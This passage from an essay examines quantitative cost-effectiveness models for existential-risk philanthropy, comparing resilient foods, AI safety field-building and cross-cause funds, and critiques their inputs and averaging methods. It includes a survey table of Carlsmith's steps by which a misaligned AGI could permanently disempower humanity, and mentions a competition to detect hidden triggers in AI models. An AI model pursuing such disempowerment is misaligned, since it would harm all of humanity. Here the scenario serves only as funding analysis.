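| 2022, Sandberg's inputs | 4 (93%) | 10 (97%) | 100 (99%) |

The close agreement between the two 2022 versions is partly luck. The new survey went to 32 people, and the eight who replied put the loss from a nuclear war at 42% of the future's value on average. Sandberg put it at 7%. He also thought preparation would help less, but he assumed that it would stay useful for about 75 years instead of 20 and would cost half as much. For nuclear war alone, the averages multiply out as follows:

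Survey: 0.6% × 42% × 30% × 20 years / $80 million ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar

Sandberg: 0.5% × 7% × 20% × 75 years / $40 million ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar

If Sandberg's version used the survey version's time horizon and cost, its figure would be 7.5 times lower, and the last dollar spent on foods would do about half as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety. The two versions differed even more on the smaller food shocks, where the average loss was 13% of the future's value in the survey version and 0.03% in Sandberg's.

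### Was the AI model a fair opponent?

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked three outsiders to assess *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Bates, Hanea and Janzwood (2023) gave it overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Alex Bates, who works on cost-effectiveness analysis, wrote the most critical evaluation.

Bates mainly objected to using AI safety as the yardstick. The article argues that AI safety must be worth funding because the existential risk community funds it, so anything better must be worth funding too. That works only if the AI model resembles what those funders believe. Otherwise, he pointed out, a mediocre case for foods could look excellent beside an exceptionally poor case for AI safety. He would have compared each option with doing nothing.

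In their reply, the article's authors cited a figure that Open Philanthropy had published too late for them to use. It valued the last dollar the grantmaker expected to spend at one world saved per $200 trillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per dollar. The authors put their median for foods at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar and called this 10,000 times better. (The ratio of those two numbers is actually 40,000. The reply also converts the median into 500 hundredths of a percentage point per billion dollars, when it should be 2,000.)

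The Open Philanthropy figure is also a more direct answer to Bates's suspicion than the reply was. The middle of the article's range for AI safety is about 4 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, some 80 times better than Open Philanthropy's last dollar, so by that standard the estimate was generous. But a funder's last dollar is the least valuable one it means to spend, and people who favour AI safety may value the next grant much more highly. Dickens's middle value in 2016 was 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, about 500 times the article's. Some of the gap comes from one input, the effect of doubling all AI safety work. The article assumes this would avert 3% of the bad scenarios on average, whereas Dickens's middle value was 26%. Using 26% in the article's model would make AI safety nearly nine times as cost-effective, enough to beat the last dollar for foods in both versions, but not the next dollar. The survey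 didn't cover this input.

Bates also doubted the survey because two of its eight respondents had co-written the article. He said Sandberg's version was in effect another survey with one respondent, who was also an author. The authors replied that Sandberg had not seen the inputs to the survey version. That rules out direct copying, but it doesn't make his version an independent check.

The article says that reversing the result required setting three to five of the most important inputs to their pessimistic ends at once. Bates thought this overstated the certainty, since the authors had chosen those ends themselves. He also called it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could offset some 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, when the model assumed that supply chains would survive and included no cost for spreading the knowledge. On this point, the authors agreed that their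 cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

Bates also criticised the assumption of logarithmic returns, arguing that if the money pays for an invention, the first dollar is worth nothing and the whole benefit comes with the last. The modellers replied that early research is cheap and makes later work more likely to succeed, which seems right for a programme made up of many separate foods and plans.

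Anca Hanea, a specialist in modelling uncertainty, asked whether the two halves of the model were independent. The authors accepted that they weren't, because AI might affect the chance of nuclear war and a war might destroy the factories that make AI chips. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, worried that officials would read "84% confidence" as a frequency from an experiment. Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to foods based on this article. The authors said they had never meant to take money from AI safety, only to attract more for foods.

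In a 2026 forum discussion, one of the article's authors thought that the relative value of the two causes had not changed much. AGI now seemed likely to arrive sooner, but the world would also spend far more than $3 billion on AI safety, which lowers the value of each further dollar. The war in Ukraine had raised the yearly nuclear risk. But the author accepted that preparation might matter for fewer years if AGI removes the danger. This last point especially weakens Sandberg's version, because it uses a 75-year horizon.

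The same author cited a very rough outside estimate by Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities that lowering existential risk by 0.01 percentage points through a food pilot project would cost $260 million. That is a reduction of about 4 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, almost equal to the article's middle value for AI safety and more than a hundred times lower than its values for foods. Buhl's 70% interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, so her estimate doesn't rule out the article's values for foods, but it suggests that their large advantage depends on who chooses the inputs.

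### Counting only people alive today

The value of the future cancels out in all these comparisons. But some people hold a person-affecting view of ethics, on which it is good to make people happy but much less good, or not good at all, to create happy people. On this view, most of the usual case for preventing extinction disappears. Lewis (2018) estimated how much of it remains in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*.

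Gregory Lewis began with the 7.6 billion people then alive. Their average age was 38 and world life expectancy was 70.5, so if everyone died tomorrow they would lose about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, or 1 in 10,000 each year. He also assumed that spending $1 billion in a year would cut that year's risk by a hundredth. He estimated a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year saved, with a mean of $9,200.

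Lewis called the model a "guestimate" and built it in Guesstimate. In 2021 a commenter asked why a cell in "your Guesstimate model" showed a reduction of 0.011 instead of 0.01, then realised that Lewis had entered it as a range from 0.005 to 0.02. The mean of a lognormal distribution with that range is 0.011.

The headline figure, a mean of $9,200 per life-year, makes the spending look worse than it is. Lewis estimated that each $1 billion would save an expected 330,000 or so life-years, which is about $3,000 per life-year. The mean is higher because it averages the cost per life-year over all the samples, and the cost is enormous in samples where the money achieves very little. A donor who wants to save as many life-years as possible on average should use the lower figure.

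Even at $9,200, Lewis thought preventing extinction compared well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare, though not with the best charities in global health. He warned that the choice of distributions alone could change the answer by a factor of two. The model also covers only a single year's spending. If most of the danger lies decades ahead, someone who cares only about people alive now should value the work less, because many of them will have died by then. But one commenter pointed out that the work would also prevent disasters that kill many millions without ending humanity, and thought this might make it ten times as valuable.

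The assumptions about risk matter far more than these adjustments. Another commenter assumed a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that spending $1 billion once would reduce it to 9.9%. This works out to $125 per life, compared with roughly $100,000 on Lewis's expected figures. Neither calculation counts future generations. Lewis chose cautious numbers for both the risk and the effect of spending, and noted that anyone who expects much more from the work disagrees with him mainly about the facts rather than population ethics.

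## Models after Guesstimate, 2022 to 2026

Lewis could fit his question into one Guesstimate sheet because it covered one year's spending and one kind of benefit. Later modellers wanted to follow researchers through whole careers, or to compare malaria nets with AI policy under a dozen moral views, which is awkward in a grid of cells. A modeller who needs the same calculation for seven programmes has to copy it seven times, and may miss a copy when correcting an error. Some of their models also needed far more than Guesstimate's 5,000 samples.

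Squiggle, the language from Gooen's Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, keeps Guesstimate's way of entering ranges. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities wrote squigglepy, which brings the same notation to Python. Because models in both are text, an author can write a function once and apply it to every programme, and readers can compare two versions line by line, but the inputs are no better founded than before.

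### Bates and the misleading mean

The first of the later models to attract much argument was still a spreadsheet, which Alex Bates built in Excel for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). The paper examined how uncertainty affects a chain of conditional probabilities. Bates, who later criticised the resilient foods article, entered the paper in a contest run by the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the FTX Foundation, which offered prizes for changing the fund's mind about AI risk. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrives, and treated a figure below 3% as a major change.

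Bates took his chain from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, adapted it to the fund's question, and surveyed 42 readers of forums where people discuss AI risk.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
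| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

These multiply to 18.7%. Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why nobody has detected aliens. In each of 5,000 simulations, he picked a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplied the six answers. About half the results were below 3%, and his summary figure was 1.6%.

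The skew is real, since four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a final step at 100% leaves that figure unchanged. Bates concluded that "means are misleading" and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

His 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which is found by converting each simulated probability to odds, averaging the logarithms and converting back. In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an FTX Foundation employee who had no role in the prizes explained why a funder shouldn't act on that number. Suppose a bet pays $80 if it wins and costs $20 if it loses, and the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and anyone who used it would turn the bet down.

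Another commenter used only Bates's own results. Bates had put a 7.6% chance on worlds where the risk exceeds 35%, and those worlds alone contribute 2.7 percentage points, which is more than 1.6%.

The ordinary mean of the simulations was 9.65%. A third commenter noted that finding it didn't require a simulation, because with independent draws the mean of the product is the product of the means. Bates did that multiplication and got 9.74%, with the small gap due to missing answers. He had also used the geometric mean of odds to average the answers to each step, which produced the 18.7% figure. That method gives a higher figure than the ordinary mean when most answers are above 50%, as they were for the separate steps, and a lower one when most are below 50%, as they were for the final products. Much of the apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the averaging method.

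Bates accepted that the choice of average was open to argument and said that his main point was the distribution. If a house has either a 1% or a 50% chance of catching fire each year, depending on who wired it, the owner should find out who wired it before buying insurance priced for the average house. This reasoning depends on the spread describing real differences between houses, whereas Bates's spread describes disagreement between people. Two respondents might both answer 50%, one because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly hopeless, and the other because they think the outcome depends on chance events in 2040. Their answers look the same in the data, but only the first respondent has a reason to fund research into how hard alignment is.

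Bates's estimate was also sensitive to outliers. When a commenter asked about them, he dropped the most extreme tenth of the answers to each question, and his estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He called this "an important limitation" that he had overlooked. With those answers removed, only one step, whether people could contain a misbehaving AGI, still had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more.

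Low answers also came in clusters. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one probability under 10%, and three of them gave three or more such answers. Shuffling spreads these answers across more of the simulated chains, so nearly 40% of the chains contain a low answer, although only 24% of the respondents gave one. This helps explain why the simulated mean was so far below 23.2%, the respondents' average answer when Bates asked them directly for the overall risk.

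Carlsmith's model multiplies the probabilities of six steps. At 50% each, they give 1.6%, the same as Bates's headline figure, so people who hedge towards the middle produce a low risk whatever they believe about AI. Several commenters thought that catastrophe could come by many routes, and that a modeller should add their probabilities. Bates replied that they should publish such a model, since Carlsmith's was the only complete one he had found. That's a fair challenge, but the lack of a rival model is weak evidence that Carlsmith's is right.

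Open Philanthropy later gave the essay a $25,000 third prize in its own contest. Schukraft wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries. The employee said that the Future Fund's unpublished cost-benefit estimates already used distributions, and that a colleague was discussing improvements to Squiggle with its makers.

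### Counting research years instead of catastrophes

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, commissioned models that estimate what a programme adds to safety research and leave out the probability of catastrophe. The modellers reasoned that participants and their research topics are easier to observe than changes in extinction risk. They wrote the models in Python and published the code.

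The unit is the quality-adjusted research year. It stands for 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less. A professor's hour is worth ten of a scientist's, and a PhD student's or an engineer's is worth a tenth. For each participant, the model calculates

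scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

once with the programme and once without it, and takes the difference. In the simplest example, $100,000 reaches 100 researchers and each becomes 1% likely to spend a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. That makes 0.6 research years each, 60 in all, or 600 per $1 million.

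The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a competition, a workshop and a social event, all at NeurIPS or a similar machine learning conference. A companion analysis covers programs for students.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
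| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Competition to detect hidden triggers ("trojans") in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Comparison: fund a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
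| Comparison: fund a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social comes first mainly because it cost about $15 per guest. That implies roughly 350 guests, each producing an extra 0.43 research years, or about five months of a scientist's work. The modellers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as a guest. They assumed only a tiny shift in each guest's later research, but this adds up over a long career, and they multiplied it by ten for professors. Because a social is hard to scale up, they didn't conclude that the center should drop workshops and competitions.

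The time discount lowers the estimated value of student programmes. The model treats research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today, so one research year now is worth six in eight years' time, about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes worth 20% more each year, because it can study more advanced AI, would value a year now at 0.23 of a year then, a 26-fold difference from changing this one input.

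Relevance matters even more. The center rated research on trojans ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and research on making AI averse to seeking power a hundred times as relevant. It estimated that switching between two plausible views about relevance could change a programme's impact more than a thousandfold. These weights replace the input Dickens used in 2016, the effect of doubling all safety research. The models don't state how much research lowers the risk of catastrophe, but they still depend on the center's judgment of which research lowers it more. The center called its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and acknowledged that the unit gives no value to politicians, lobbyists or military leaders.

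Because the code was published, readers could look for the assumptions themselves. One asked how a scientist could produce 84 research years in one year. The answer was that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic with ten times the relevance, which makes 100 before small discounts. Another reader then searched the parameter files for the tenfold ability, but found every ability variable set to one. The average also printed as one. The published total must include the factor somewhere, since relevance alone would give about 8.4. Without the ability factor, funding a scientist would yield 17 research years per $1 million, slightly less than the summer course, instead of 170.

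The center said the models had helped it evaluate programmes, and that it intended them to support decisions, not make them. A reader later asked whether the results had changed which programmes it ran, and whether it still used the approach.

### Rethink Priorities' model and the value of later centuries

Later in 2023 Rethink Priorities released a web tool that compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk in a single unit, the equivalent of years of healthy human life per $1,000. Users supply their own distributions, and the tool draws 150,000 samples from each. It also simulates whether a project succeeds. In most samples a project to prevent extinction changes nothing, either because no catastrophe was coming or because one happens anyway. In a few it saves a future that may last thousands of years, and in a few others it causes extinction.

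When the tool included a long future, 150,000 samples were far too few. The average swung between positive and negative from one run to the next and settled only after billions of samples. For example, if a project changes the outcome in one sample in a million, there is an 86% chance that 150,000 samples contain no such case. By default, the tool therefore stops counting after 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support.

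Rethink Priorities listed other limits. A distribution can make ignorance look like measured uncertainty. The tool can't account for factors its designers left out, and it treats all inputs as independent. That last assumption could decide the answer, because if the projects most likely to backfire belong to futures where humanity spreads quickly through space, their expected value could turn "massively negative". One reader noticed that the tool counts the benefits of preventing extinction for up to 1,000 years but takes the value of a health charity as given.

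The designers found that two inputs mattered most, the time until extinction and the speed of expansion into space. The philosopher David Thorstad explains why the first matters so much in a structural objection. His objection is relevant to every model that multiplies a reduction in risk by a vast future, including the models behind the dispute over MIRI's population figures.

Suppose every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is

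v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

If an intervention removes a fraction f of this century's risk, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything that follows, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. A higher r means there is more risk to remove now, but also a shorter future to save. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century's worth of value, which may be a lot but is not astronomical.

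The usual reply is that r won't stay constant. Humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which better institutions, safe AI or settlements in space bring the risk down to a low level. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, the gain is 200fv. But the gain shrinks the longer the 20% risk lasts, to about 28fv if it lasts ten centuries and about 4fv if it lasts twenty.

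The objection also depends on v, the value of a century, staying constant. Rethink Priorities assumed that settlers would expand at a steady speed in every direction, so the settled volume grows with the cube of time. If v grows in the same way, the gain is about 600fv even with a permanent 20% risk. A modeller can therefore avoid Thorstad's result only by defending a claim about later risk or later growth, and nothing a safety organisation does with this year's budget provides evidence for either.

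### Careers, animals and the missing GiveWell

Dickens has also moved from Excel to Squiggle. His newer Squiggle model estimates the value of work to align AI with animal welfare, which is similar to the option that briefly looked best to him in 2016.

In 2025 forum users discussed why AI safety has no GiveWell, the organisation that ranks global health charities by what they achieve per dollar. Part of the difficulty is that GiveWell can use trials that compare deaths with and without malaria nets, and AI safety has no equivalent. Research years can be counted, but they are only comparable if modellers mean the same thing by them, which so far is hard to check. Another estimate of field-building assumed that $30,000 produces a new researcher who does ten quality-adjusted years of work, or 333 years per $1 million. It described this as close to the Center for AI Safety's figure for its summer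 course, but that figure was 19, and the center's figure near 333 was for undergraduate stipends. Even if the figures had matched, the comparison would mean little without agreement on relevance and on the time discount.

A 2026 calculator for people considering a career in AI safety uses almost the same unit. It counts each of a person's first two years as 30% of a fully productive year, each of the next two as 70% and each later year as 80%. Someone who works for 3.6 years therefore contributes 1.7 adjusted years. The calculator divides this by a total of about 15,000 for the whole field, giving a share of roughly 1 in 8,800. The Global Priorities Project took the same approach in 2015 but used headcount instead of years of work.

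The calculator also counts the contribution as zero if someone equally good would have taken the job. As evidence that replacements aren't guaranteed, it cites MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, where applications grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. But a shortage of jobs would produce the same figures, and in that case a rejected applicant might well have done the work.

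Commenters pointed out that the work could also do harm. For example, safety research might speed up AI development by making AI more useful. Estimating someone's impact as a share of the field's total leaves this out, because every share is positive. If there is a 30% chance that someone's work does as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, its expected value falls by 60%. At 50%, the expected value is zero, and assuming a larger future doesn't change that.

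### The Cross-Cause Fund

The newest of these models most clearly directs donors' money. On 20 May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among other funds by formula. The recipients at launch included GiveWell's All Grants Fund, three animal welfare funds and Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. The fund has completed its first distribution round, of more than $700,000.

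The model first estimates each fund's effects over six periods, from the next five years to beyond 500 years. It then scores the results under fourteen worldviews, which are sets of positions on matters such as how much animal suffering and the far future count and how much risk is acceptable. The model divides an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives more. At launch, it combined the choices made under each worldview by nine methods, including one modelled on bargaining. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now describes six methods.

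The size of the future was a problem here as well. A commenter asked whether the result would change sharply if a worldview gave the period beyond 500 years any weight instead of none. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities confirmed that it could, because nearly all the expected benefit of preventing extinction lies in that period. Some of the fourteen worldviews give it no weight, which stops it from deciding the whole allocation. The Oxford students had used a sceptical prior to hold such numbers down, whereas this fund relies on other worldviews to outweigh them. Both methods require someone to choose how much influence the far future gets, which for the fund means choosing the weights on the worldviews.

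The dispute over Bates's average would matter little to the other causes. At launch, each worldview reduced the scores of funds outside AI by a percentage equal to its probability of an AI catastrophe. Raising that probability from 1.6% to 9.65% would lower a malaria charity's score by about 8%. The results are more sensitive to how extinction risk is divided among AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in this division can shift "significant portions of the allocation".

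The assumed budget of $200 million is also a problem, because the whole first round was $700,000, less than one $2 million step. Over $200 million, diminishing returns shift money from the best funds to the next best, but $700,000 would hardly have lowered any fund's returns. The larger budget makes sense if the fund expects to grow or sees its split as advice to other donors, but the split is probably too even for the money it has actually distributed.

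Nick Laing, a forum user, worried about who had made the many judgement calls. He said that half of the research team he looked at had advocated for animals and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that Laing had not identified the main contributors, that the project's leader had begun in global health research, and that critics could check the published inputs and say which were wrong. Laing still thought that a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices needed a more mixed team. He added that people still argue about whether those who work on AI risk have so far done more good than harm.
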